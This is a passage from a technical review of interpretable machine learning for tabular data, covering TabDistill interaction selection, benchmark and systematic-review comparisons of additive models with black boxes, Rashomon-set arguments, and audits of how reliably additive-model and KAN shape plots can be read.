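TabDistill first gives the data set to TabPFN. It then takes each example in turn, masks different subsets of its inputs and records how the network's prediction changes. Suppose the predicted risk for one patient is 0.10 with both age and blood pressure masked, 0.15 with only age visible, 0.18 with only blood pressure visible and 0.40 with both visible. If the two effects simply added up, the last figure would be 0.23. The interaction is the difference:

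$$0.40-0.15-0.18+0.10=0.17$$

With five inputs there are 32 subsets to mask, but with 20 there are over a million. TabDistill therefore uses SPEX, which tries only some of the subsets and assumes that a few interactions explain most of the changes. It looks for interactions among up to three inputs. TabDistill counts how often each interaction appears across the examples and fits an EBM with the most frequent ones.

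Jia and colleagues tested this on 35 regression and 44 classification data sets, again with fewer than 2,000 examples and ten inputs. They compared TabDistill with the search by Lou and colleagues that EBMs normally use, a method that extracts rules from a random forest, and six variants of TabDistill itself. When the EBM could have only one interaction, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.8 on the regression tasks, against 3.6 for the usual search and 6.7 for the rules. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.2, 4.9 and 4.7. The choice of interactions therefore mattered more when the EBM could have only one, which is also when the model is easier to read.

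For classification, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. TabDistill ranked better on average by accuracy for every number of interactions, but the usual search ranked slightly better by AUC with five or six interactions.

The pairwise search can miss interactions among three inputs. In a data set of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars with seven inputs, TabDistill found an interaction between longitude, latitude and model type. Prices varied by location differently for sport models than for the rest. With ten interactions, the resulting EBM explained 86% of the variance in price and did better than the EBMs with interactions from the other two methods. Three-way terms are usually hard to plot, but this one needs only one map per model type, and there are few types.

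The pretrained network adds outside knowledge that a small sample lacks. But it can also pass on its errors, and Jia and colleagues warn that false or unstable interactions may end up in the additive model. They checked stability by repeating the selection with fewer samples. With 100 samples instead of 500, TabDistill kept about 60% of its eight chosen interactions on average, and the usual search kept 58%. With 300 samples, TabDistill's figure rose to 88%, while the usual search's hardly changed, at 59%.

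## Large benchmarks and systematic reviews of tabular prediction

In experiments on single small data sets, the best model has been a KAN, an MLP, a random forest or an additive model, depending on the data and on how well the researchers tuned each model. Benchmarks reduce this problem by running many models on many data sets under the same rules, and systematic reviews collect published comparisons. Most of these larger studies find little average difference between additive models and black boxes. The main exception is TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark on which several black boxes clearly beat the best additive model.

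### Additive models on shared data sets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets. They tuned the models by search and cross-validation, using 68,500 runs in total, or about 245 for each model on each data set. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

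A single tie rules out a strict trade-off, so this conclusion would hold even if black boxes led on most of the data sets. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes modern additive models as "competitive" in an earlier evaluation of five additive models and six common models on twelve data sets. Both studies emphasise newer additive models, so their conclusions may not apply to classical splines.

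Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that classical splines also do well on small tabular data sets. The table below covers five of their real data sets, the largest of which has 1,049 rows. Each number is a model's prediction error as a percentage of the additive spline model's error, so a number above 100 means the model did worse than the additive spline model.

| Data set | EBM | GAMI-Net | MLP | Random forest | XGBoost |
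|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO2 | 94 | 100 | 105 | 94 | 99 |
| Sensory | 89 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 104 |
| Disclosure | 100 | 100 | 101 | 101 | 118 |
| ERA | 100 | 100 | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Treasury | 119 | 103 | 112 | 114 | 118 |

The splines beat the MLP on four of the five data sets and XGBoost on four. Many of the differences in error are smaller than the variation between repetitions, which on Treasury was 10% to 16% of each model's error. Still, the MLP and XGBoost show no general advantage. Yang and colleagues fitted the splines with PyGAM, which ranked below linear regression in the comparison by Jia and colleagues, so the data and settings evidently matter as much as the type of model.

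Fitting curves reduced error on some of these data sets but made little difference on others. A model made of straight lines had more than four times the error of the splines on Treasury, but its error was within 1% of theirs on Disclosure.

Classical splines can run out of memory on very large data sets. *NODE-GAM* (2021) reports that this happened to the spline program on five of six data sets with more than 500,000 examples each, on a computer cluster with 120 GB of memory. The same tests included NODE, a deep network that imitates decision trees, and additive versions of it. On two of the data sets, Higgs and Year, the unrestricted network substantially beat every additive model, including those with pair terms, which suggests that interactions among three or more inputs matter there. On the smaller data sets, all the additive models performed about equally well, and the version of NODE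 with pair terms slightly outperformed the unrestricted models.

### Where explainable boosting machines rank on TabArena

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality, small size or the lack of a real prediction task. Only 13 of the 196 data sets in an older benchmark by McElfresh and colleagues passed. Older results about which model is best on tables may therefore rest on many data sets that don't represent real problems. According to *Position* (2026), the outcome is yes or no in 30 of the 51 tasks, one of several classes in eight, and a number in 13.

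TabArena rates models with the Elo system from chess. On each data set, the more accurate of two models wins. If model A has a rating $g$ points above model B's, the expected share of data sets on which A wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-g/400}}$$

A rating gap of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the leaderboard from June 2026, lists the best version of each model. EBM, the additive model built from small trees, ranks 16th of 18. The last column applies the formula above to its rating.

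| Model | Rating | Expected wins for EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained network) | 1,673 | 9% |
| RealMLP (an improved MLP) | 1,513 | 20% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,433 | 28% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,375 | 36% |
| EBM | 1,272 | – |
| Random forest | 1,171 | 64% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 86% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between EBM and boosted trees, since the 95% confidence intervals of EBM and XGBoost don't overlap. Codesota describes the gap of roughly 160 points between EBM and LightGBM as what users give up for full interpretability. But the rating counts wins without measuring their size, so a model that always loses by 0.001 in AUC gets the same rating as one that always loses by 0.1. A hospital can't tell from these ratings how much accuracy it would lose by choosing EBM.

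The EBM on the leaderboard may also be harder to read than the one a doctor would use. Its rating of 1,272 is for a weighted average of many EBMs with different settings. For a numerical outcome, averaging additive models gives another additive model, but it contains every pair term that any of them uses. For a yes/no outcome, an EBM's curves add up in log-odds, so an average of predicted probabilities is not exactly a sum of curves. A single, readable EBM could well have a lower rating.

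Averaging affects the other models too. In Erickson and colleagues' first leaderboard, neural networks led only after the researchers averaged versions with different settings. Without this step, CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, came first. When they chose settings on a single held-out part of the data instead of by cross-validation, all models did worse and the order changed. Several of the researchers declare that they helped to develop TabPFNv2, TabICL or RealMLP, three of the models compared. EBM probably had a fair chance, however, because its developers contributed to its tuning ranges.

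TabArena covers data sets with 500 to 250,000 training examples, so it offers little evidence about a hospital with 100 patients. Its first version also had no classical spline model among its 16 entries. Codesota rates TabPFN-3 above LightGBM by 253 points on 36 smaller data sets but lists no rating for EBM. Jia and colleagues rank EBM ahead of XGBoost on regression tables with fewer than 2,000 rows, which is closer to the hospital's case. The two results are compatible if EBM performs worse relative to other models as the data grow, although the studies also used different methods to tune and combine the models.

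### Additive models and neural networks in 143 papers

In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke instead searched a research database for papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same real data. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English that reported performance on data outside the training set. Of 444 papers, 143 qualified, with results for 430 data sets. The data sets had a median of 1,400 examples and seven inputs.

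The papers' own conclusions slightly favoured networks. The papers reported that the network was better on 27% of the data sets, the additive model was better on 19% and the two were equivalent on 9%. For the remaining 46%, the conclusion was unclear, often because the paper was mainly about a third model.

Doohan and colleagues therefore analysed the reported scores directly. For root-mean-square error (RMSE), they calculated

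$$\log\frac{\text{RMSE of the additive model}}{\text{RMSE of the network}}$$

which is positive when the network is better. For AUC and for $R^2$, the share of variance explained, they used one minus the score in place of the error. If the additive model has an AUC of 0.80 and the network 0.82, the result is $\log(0.20/0.18)$, or about 0.11.

They then fitted a mixed-effects model to each of the three measures. Each model relates the log ratio to year, field, sample size, number of inputs and network size. It also gives every paper its own offset, because results from the same research team tend to be similar. Without the offset, a paper with 20 similar data sets would count as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

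None of the three analyses showed a consistent winner. The log ratios scattered widely around zero, and the intercepts of the three models did not differ significantly from zero. The scatter is better evidence than the intercepts, which apply only to a network with no more than about six parameters, fitted to a 2011 engineering data set with at most 350 examples and five inputs. Even for that case, the RMSE intercept of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.28, so the additive model's error could be anywhere from about 36% lower than the network's to 93% higher.

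The offsets for individual papers were large, accounting for 77% of the variation that the RMSE model could not otherwise explain and 97% in the AUC model. A paper whose offset is one standard deviation above average has an RMSE ratio about 1.7 times as high as a typical paper's. The results therefore depended heavily on which team ran the comparison, perhaps because teams differ in how they prepare data and tune models.

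Among data sets of known size, sample size had a significant effect only in the AUC analysis. Additive models did better than networks on data sets with up to 350 examples in studies from before 2017, while networks had a slight advantage on data sets with more than 2,800 examples until about 2015. Neither difference was significant in later years. More inputs also slightly favoured networks in the AUC analysis, but this effect disappeared when Doohan and colleagues left out data sets with missing information. Nothing was significant in the $R^2$ analysis.

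These results agree with the theory, which predicts that additive models do best on small samples. But the AUC analysis estimates 22 coefficients from 111 data sets in 37 papers. Since results within a paper are almost perfectly correlated, the data amount to little more than 37 independent observations. The confidence bands are also wide, so a difference may still exist where it is no longer significant.

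The networks in these papers were mostly tiny. Among papers that gave the details, the median network had 21 parameters outside the first layer, and 70% of the data sets with a known depth involved a single hidden layer. By the same count, the hospital's MLP has 289 parameters and would be in the review's largest size group. The review therefore supports the claim that additive models keep up with small networks, but it is weak evidence about deep ones. Doohan and colleagues note that comparisons between additive models and newer kinds of networks are lacking.

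Poor reporting limits the analysis further. The papers gave the sample size, the number of inputs and the network's size for only 21% of the data sets. Most papers also left out how they tuned the network, or how they chose the knots and penalties of the additive model. When a paper tried several versions of a model, the reviewers recorded the best one, which favours the kind of model tried in more versions. Almost half of the papers are about environmental science or agriculture, and only 12 are about health. Doohan and colleagues suggest reanalysing all the data sets under one protocol, which would remove most of these problems.

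### An earlier review of clinical predictions

A similar result had already appeared in medicine. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 clinical studies that compared logistic regression with methods such as decision trees, random forests and neural networks. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs.

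The reviewers checked every comparison for five signs of bias. They rated a comparison at high risk of bias if, for example, the two models had received different inputs or the researchers had tuned a model on the same patients they used to test it. They gave the same rating when the paper was unclear on any of the five points.

| Comparisons | Number | Advantage of machine learning, in log-odds of AUC | 95% confidence interval |
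|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, an advantage of 0.34 on the logit scale gives machine learning an AUC of about 0.81. Machine learning had this advantage only in the comparisons at high risk of bias, so much of it may come from flawed methods. In the comparisons at low risk, the interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.71 to 0.78. This rules out a large average benefit but not one of 0.03, which could matter to a hospital that screens thousands of patients.

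The result is striking because logistic regression is even more restricted than an additive spline model. Only seven of the 71 studies examined whether an input had a curved effect, and 63 did not mention interactions. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that the amount of noise may matter. Machine learning works well on tasks such as handwriting recognition, where the inputs nearly determine the answer, but clinical outcomes often depend heavily on things nobody measured.

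The studies also had little data relative to the number of inputs. The median was eight events per candidate input, where an event is a patient with the rarer outcome. If 20 of the hospital's 100 patients return within 30 days, it has only four events for each of its five measurements. Most of the studies (79%) did not examine calibration, such as whether about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% actually have the outcome. Models with the same AUC can still differ in calibration, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients.

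### What a tie can hide

The average difference in performance between two models can be close to zero because they perform alike on every data set or because each wins on different ones. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, and they criticise earlier evaluations for often reporting only aggregate performance.

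The results in *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) vary widely across data sets. The scores below are macro F1, which weights all classes equally and is 1 for perfect predictions.

| Data set | Examples | Logistic regression | MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
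| Churn | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

A benchmark of datasets like Credit, Adult and Spambase would show a near tie, while one of datasets like Gesture, Covertype and Car would show a huge gap. Car has only 1,728 examples, so a small sample doesn't guarantee that a simple model will do as well as a flexible one. The table probably overstates how much an additive spline model would lose, because logistic regression, unlike a spline model, can't fit curved effects. Interactions may explain only part of the gap.

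Whether interpretable models tie with black boxes on Car also depends on which models count as interpretable. A single decision tree scored 0.932. Elhadri and colleagues' network, which they call fully interpretable, matched the MLP at 0.955. But explaining one of its predictions on Car takes about 27 learned features. A separate program searches for a short rule to describe each feature, and it can't always find one.

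Tables also contain the results of earlier human work. Suppose the risk of readmission is a U-shaped function of body mass index (weight divided by height squared), high for both very thin and very heavy patients. If the table has a column for body mass index, an additive model needs only one curve. If it has only separate columns for weight and height, no sum of two curves can reproduce the effect, because whether a weight is healthy depends on the patient's height. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet had already accounted for this interaction when he devised the index in the 19th century. The same additive model might do much worse on a table of raw measurements.

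Feature engineering could change the ranking in either direction. Erickson and colleagues list its absence as a limitation of TabArena, which gives models the data sets as they are. An analyst who can read the model may notice a missing interaction and add a column for it, as Rudin argued in defense of simple models, but none of these benchmarks measures that advantage.

Finding no significant difference between two models also doesn't show that they are equally accurate. Suppose the hospital tests two models by cross-validation on its 100 patients, and their predictions differ for ten of them. One model is right about eight of the ten and the other model is right about the other two, so their accuracies differ by six percentage points. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the hospital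 would report no significant difference.

Whole benchmarks can also be too small to detect a real difference reliably. LightGBM's lead over EBM on TabArena corresponds to winning on about 72% of data sets. In a benchmark of 20 data sets, the number that Kruschel and colleagues used, a model needs 15 wins for a significant result if the test only counts wins. With a true win rate of 72%, LightGBM would reach 15 a little less than half the time. Two researchers could therefore run equally careful benchmarks and disagree about whether boosted trees beat EBMs.

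To show that a readable model is good enough, a hospital would have to decide beforehand how much AUC it is willing to lose, say 0.02, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. The low-risk comparisons in Christodoulou and colleagues would fail this test at an AUC of 0.75, since their interval includes a loss of about 0.03.

### Why noisy data may leave room for simple models

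Rudin and several colleagues have proposed an explanation for the many ties. Their argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains all models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For a class of models $H$ with a best-fitting member $\hat f$, the set is

$$\{f\in H:\ \hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

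where $\hat L$ is the loss on the training data and $\theta$ is a small tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in $H$ that belong to this set.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, relates the size of the Rashomon set to whether it contains simple models. Suppose that every complicated model in $H$ has a simple model within a distance $\delta$, and that the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius $\delta$, meaning some model and everything within $\delta$ of it. The ball then contains a simple model, which fits almost as well as the best model because it is in the Rashomon set. If the set has room for four separate balls of this radius, it contains at least four simple models.

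*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in a class that are close to the best one, is often large in fields such as healthcare, lending and criminal justice. If hospital readmission depends largely on chance, for example, a model's loss varies more from one sample of patients to another, and the gap between its performance on the training data and on new patients tends to grow. An analyst who sees this gap in cross-validation switches to a simpler class of models, where the ratio is larger. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that an even simpler class is then likely to contain models that are about as accurate.

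In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin writes that this argument requires the data to be noisy enough and the simpler class to be able to represent the functions of the more complex class well enough.

The first condition matters partly because noise hides differences between models, as it does in any test on real data. For the earlier target $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, the best additive model's squared error on new outcomes is only 11% higher than the true function's when the noise variance is 1, but twelve times the true function's when the variance is 0.01.

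With limited data, noise also gives the additive model a real advantage. Doubling the noise variance doubles the sample size up to which the additive model is closer to the truth than the full grid. For a hospital with 100 patients and unpredictable outcomes, this advantage may matter more than the size of the Rashomon set.

The second condition can fail for additive models. Every additive model is at least a root-mean-square distance of 1/3 from this target, so $\delta$ must be at least 1/3. If the Rashomon set is too small to contain a ball of this size, the theorem guarantees nothing. An analyst can't check the condition without knowing how strong the interactions are, which is the question in dispute.

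Elhadri and colleagues' data sets allow a rough test of the explanation that noise produces ties. If it does, logistic regression should keep up where even the best model does poorly and fall behind where the best model is nearly perfect. Credit and Adult fit the first half of this prediction, and Car and Covertype fit the second. Spambase and Gesture don't fit. On Spambase, XGBoost reached 0.957 and logistic regression was close behind. On Gesture, XGBoost reached only 0.638, but logistic regression scored 0.224. Gesture is not a clear refutation, because a low score can also mean that a task is complicated rather than noisy. Still, noise alone doesn't predict which data sets produce ties.

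Rudin and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: if very different methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model of similar accuracy may exist. The rule is more useful when only complicated methods tie, because if logistic regression ties with them, the analyst already has a simple model. With 100 patients, similar scores may only mean that the sample is too small to reveal differences between the models.

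The theory also guarantees only that some simpler model exists, which need not be a sum of curves. The Rashomon set may contain many candidates that make different predictions for individual patients. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that even several additive models can predict about equally well while their plots differ significantly. For example, two additive models with the same AUC could show a doctor different curves for blood pressure.

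## Audits of whether the fitted curves can be read and trusted

The claim that readable models lose little accuracy assumes that the fitted models are readable, and accuracy tables can't show whether they are. A doctor looking at a model's blood pressure curve needs to know whether the data determine its shape, whether another program would have drawn the same curve, and whether people understand such plots.

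### One KAN, many sets of curves

A KAN's predictions don't determine its curves. Consider a KAN with one hidden node, which applies an outer curve $g$ to the sum of two inner curves $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$. Both of these sets of curves give the function $\exp(x_1+x_2^2)$:

$$\psi_1=x_1,\qquad \psi_2=x_2^2,\qquad g(u)=e^{u}$$

$$\psi_1=-2x_1,\qquad \psi_2=-2x_2^2,\qquad g(u)=e^{-u/2}$$

The two KANs make the same prediction for every patient, but the curve for $x_1$ rises in the first and falls twice as steeply in the second. A doctor who looked only at the inner curves of the second KAN would think a higher $x_1$ lowers the prediction.

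Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that this freedom is general. If we multiply all the inner curves of a unit by the same nonzero number and stretch the outer curve to match, the KAN's output doesn't change. Shifting each curve so that its average is zero, as statisticians often do to pin curves down, doesn't remove this freedom, because any multiple of such a curve also averages zero. An effect can also be split between units in different ways. If two units have straight lines as outer curves and age has a total effect of $2x$, each may contribute $x$, or one may contribute $5x$ and the other $-3x$.

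This is why the convergence theorem for KANs applies to the predictions but not to the plotted curves. Liu, Chatzi and Lai describe a sequence of best fits that alternates between one set of inner curves and its mirror image as the sample grows. The predictions approach the truth at the optimal rate even though the inner curves never converge.

The size of a curve is also a doubtful guide to its importance, although pruning relies on it. In principle, shrinking a node's inner curves to a thousandth of their size and stretching its outer curve to compensate would leave every prediction unchanged but mark the node for deletion. Sizes can be compared within one node, because the same factor applies to all its inner curves, but not between nodes.

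The curves are almost unique when the KAN has a single additive unit, at least two inputs have an effect, all the curves are continuous, and the outer curve always rises or always falls. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that if the modeller then centres the inner curves and fixes their total size, the only remaining choice is whether to flip them all at once. Requiring the outer curve to rise removes that choice.

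The pruned network from the original KAN paper, with one hidden node and an exponential as its outer curve, meets these conditions. The unpruned version has five hidden nodes, and uniqueness for more than one is an open problem. Even the additive target in the simulations by Liu, Chatzi and Lai falls outside the theorem, because its outer curve is a sine that rises and then falls.

### Smooth targets and jagged splines

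Hägg and colleagues trained a Sprecher network, which shares one inner and one outer spline among all the inputs of a block, on data they generated from a known one-input formula of the same form. The network fitted the data very accurately, but its splines only partly resembled the ones in the formula. The outer spline could oscillate strongly even when the true outer function was smooth.

They expected this, because the data don't determine how the network divides the function among its splines. With a single input, one can apply any strictly increasing function to the inner curve and reverse it in the outer curve, leaving the network's output unchanged. They advise readers to treat the plots as qualitative.

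KANs can have the same problem. Hägg and colleagues fitted a Sprecher network and a KAN, each with about 1,200 parameters, to $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$. The mean squared errors were similar (0.043 and 0.053), but the outer splines of the Sprecher network oscillated, and many of the KAN's 27 curves were jagged. Liu, Wang and colleagues had obtained clean curves for the same function with a penalty and pruning. Hägg and colleagues switched off several training aids, so their comparison doesn't show KANs at their best, but it suggests that the clean curves were due in large part to the penalty and pruning.

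Coarse splines also help keep the curves smooth. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) reports smooth curves in a small language model built from KAN layers, but each curve had only five basis functions, so it could not oscillate much.

### Correlated inputs and concurvity

An additive model has no outer curve to learn, so its curves can't flip or stretch in this way. If the inputs are independent, its curves are unique except for constants that can be shifted between them, and centring each curve fixes those constants. Pair terms add another ambiguity, because they can absorb part of a single-input effect unless the modeller prevents it.

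Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Concurvity means that some curve of one input nearly equals a sum of curves of the others. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) describes it as collinearity among the transformed inputs, so it extends a familiar problem of linear regression to curves. If $h_1(x_1)\approx h_2(x_2)$ for the patients in the data, then for any number $\Delta$

$$f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)\;\approx\;\big[f_1(x_1)+\Delta h_1(x_1)\big]+\big[f_2(x_2)-\Delta h_2(x_2)\big]$$

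The two sides make nearly the same predictions, but their plots can look completely different.

An example with straight lines shows how this depends on the sample size. Suppose two of the hospital's laboratory values both reflect kidney function and have a correlation of 0.9. Both values and the noise have a standard deviation of 1, and each value has a true slope of 0.3. With 100 patients, least squares estimates the sum of the two slopes with a standard error of 0.10, but their difference with a standard error of 0.45. Estimated slopes of 0.5 and 0.1 would be unremarkable. The first slope would be estimated as negative in about one sample in ten, and the second in another tenth of samples.

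Using slopes of 0.5 and 0.1 instead of 0.3 and 0.3 would barely show in a test of accuracy, because it raises the mean squared error on new patients only from 1 to 1.008. A small sample can therefore be large enough to predict well but too small to show which laboratory value matters. With 10,000 patients, the standard error of the difference between the slopes falls to 0.045, and the estimated slopes practically never have the wrong sign.

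Flexible curves make this worse. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes dependence in the whole population from matches that exist only in the sample. Suppose age and blood pressure each get a curve with 60 coefficients and there are 100 patients. Because there are more coefficients than patients, some nonconstant age curve must match some blood pressure curve on every patient, even if age and blood pressure are unrelated in the population. More data can remove this kind of match, but more flexible models need more data. With eight coefficients per curve, an exact match in 100 patients would be very unlikely.

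*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows the effect in a simulation with neural additive models, which fit each curve with a small neural network. The outcome depends directly on three inputs, $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$, but $x_5$ is almost exactly the square of another input, $x_3$. A model with the correct three inputs had a test error of 0.528, and one with $x_3$ in place of $x_5$ had 0.539. Results varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so an analyst could easily choose the wrong model and plot a strong effect for $x_3$, which has no direct effect on the outcome.

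### Equal accuracy, different stories

The same thing happens on real data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared programs for fitting additive models on ten data sets. Four of the programs had average AUCs within 0.002 of one another, but some of their plots contradicted each other.

One data set records whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. An additive spline model fitted to these data showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of EBM showed almost none. This variant adds each new small tree to the most useful input, whereas the standard EBM takes the inputs in turn. The spline model also showed risk rising strongly with the length of a defendant's jail stay, but FLAM, which fits flat steps and penalises jumps, showed no effect. The AUCs of the three models were 0.743, 0.745 and 0.742, respectively.

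Someone auditing a court's model for racial bias would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the software. The variant that adds trees to the most useful input can leave race out because correlated inputs carry much of the same information, so its predictions can be racially biased even when the plot for race is flat.

Splines had a different problem with intensive care data. The records include a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen, which doctors often don't take for healthier patients. Someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332, so a group of low-risk patients appeared at exactly that value. The EBM and FLAM curves showed a sharp drop in risk at 332. The spline couldn't fit the drop, and its curve became distorted between 300 and 600, where it underestimated the risk of other patients.

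EBM's curve also showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute them to treatment thresholds, since patients just above each one probably get more aggressive care. This is plausible, but one of their own tests casts some doubt on it. They kept the real inputs, generated new outcomes from a smooth spline model, and refitted all the models. The tree-based models' curves still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, although the true curve had neither.

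They repeated this test with several kinds of known curves and scored each program on how closely it recovered them in the worst case, from 0 for the worst program to 100 for the best. Splines averaged 35, EBM 38 and FLAM 54. Splines were also the most misleading, because their accuracy ranked furthest above their faithfulness to the true curves.

But splines scored slightly higher than EBM on the two smallest of the six data sets, which had 457 heart patients and 569 breast tumours. Chang and colleagues say they did not explore the small data sets common in the spline literature, where assuming smoothness might make up for a lack of data. Their preference for tree-based models may therefore not apply to a hospital with 100 patients.

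*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives a more encouraging rule. If two additive fits disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged, so the analyst can treat disagreement as a warning to investigate. The rule works best when the inputs are nearly independent. When concurvity is strong, two fits may disagree even though both are as good as the data allow.

### What simpler heatmaps cost

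Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair-term heatmaps from leading methods, including EBM and NODE-GAM, have such irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations that they can't be compared with expert knowledge. There are also too many heatmaps. At the default setting of five pairs per input, an EBM with 11 inputs draws one for each of the 55 possible pairs, in addition to 11 curves.

Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM) replaces them with a few simple shapes. Each component is a single hill or valley over two inputs, with roughly elliptical contours. Eight numbers describe it: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and four widths that let its steepness differ from side to side. The program learns which two inputs each component uses.

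The table shows how much this reduces predictive performance with 15 components. The first three rows give root-mean-square errors, where lower is better, and the last three give AUCs, where higher is better.

| Data set | Examples | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 20,640 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bike sharing | 17,379 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
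| White wine | 4,898 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic | 712 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult income | 13,379 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 70,692 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike says that BAM is about as accurate as additive models without pairs and approaches the accuracy of those with pairs. The second claim is generous for some of the data sets. BAM's error was higher than that of the EBM with pairs by 34% on bike sharing, 27% on California housing and 8% on white wine. On the Titanic data, the only small data set, BAM did better by 0.004, which is far less than the variation between test sets. Still, the result fits the theory that small samples can't support complicated shapes.

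A version with only three components, fitted to the Titanic data, shows what a reader can learn from the plots. One component raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, another lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it slightly for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. A historian can check each of these effects against the record. But sex appears in two of the three plots, so the historian has to add them to find its full effect. Koike did not test the plots with readers and leaves concurvity among the components to future work.

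### Can people read the plots?

Recent user studies provide only indirect evidence on whether people can read and trust the fitted curves. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort needed to read 144 plots. The plots came from three kinds of additive model fitted to 20 real data sets, with the labels removed so that only the shape mattered. The number of peaks and valleys in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the plots' average ratings. Smooth curves with few turns therefore take less effort to read.

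The screening for this study may be more informative than its main result. To take part, people had to answer five standard questions about line graphs without a mistake. Of the 83 recruits, an ordinary online sample, 26 (almost a third) failed before any shape functions came up. Doctors would probably do better, but patients and jurors may not.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* tested what people can do with the plots. Its 108 participants, all with management experience, played managers of a bike-rental company. After a tutorial, each got one of 92 additive models that predicted demand about equally well, and wrote down five insights for the business. Half of the participants received a model chosen to suit their ratings, and the rest received a random one.

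Participants found the models very useful, but their insights averaged only 1.8 to 1.9 points out of 6, and choosing a model to suit the user made no significant difference. Most insights only described the plots, for example by noting that rentals were busiest on Friday and Saturday. The better ones drew a conclusion, such as that peaks in the morning and early evening suggest commuters.

The researchers awarded points for being specific, using the business context and combining several variables, so a correct description of one curve could score badly. The low scores therefore don't mean that people misread the curves. Neither study measured how often people understood a plot correctly or compared additive models with black boxes. The studies do show that people's confidence in a plot is poor evidence of how much they have learned from it.

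### What constraints can fix

Restricting the curves further can address many of these findings. A smoothness penalty removes jagged shapes and unneeded turns. It also limits the number of curves that fit a small sample equally well, which reduces the concurvity that comes from excess flexibility. But it can't separate two laboratory values that really move together, and it blurs real jumps like the one at 332.

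Analysts can also require a curve to rise or fall throughout, or to bend in only one direction. *ParamBoost* (2026) fits smooth piecewise cubic curves with such constraints. On data about how people choose between walking, cycling, driving and public transport, the constraints reduced accuracy only slightly and ensured that a longer cycling time always made cycling less attractive, consistent with theory.

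But the analyst has to know the right constraint. The researchers had expected the curves for bus and rail travel time to bend one way, found that the data didn't support this, and imposed the opposite bend. In medicine, forcing risk to rise with blood pressure would hide the danger of very low pressure.

A sparse model gives the reader fewer things to check. For classification, *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces the curve for each numerical input with at most two yes/no rules, one for unusually low values and one for unusually high ones. The table shows average AUCs over 1,000 random splits of four small data sets. The EBM had no pair terms.

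| Data set | Logistic regression | FlagGAM | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

The rules lowered AUC by 0.003 to 0.017 compared with EBM's free curves, but kept at least half of EBM's advantage over logistic regression.

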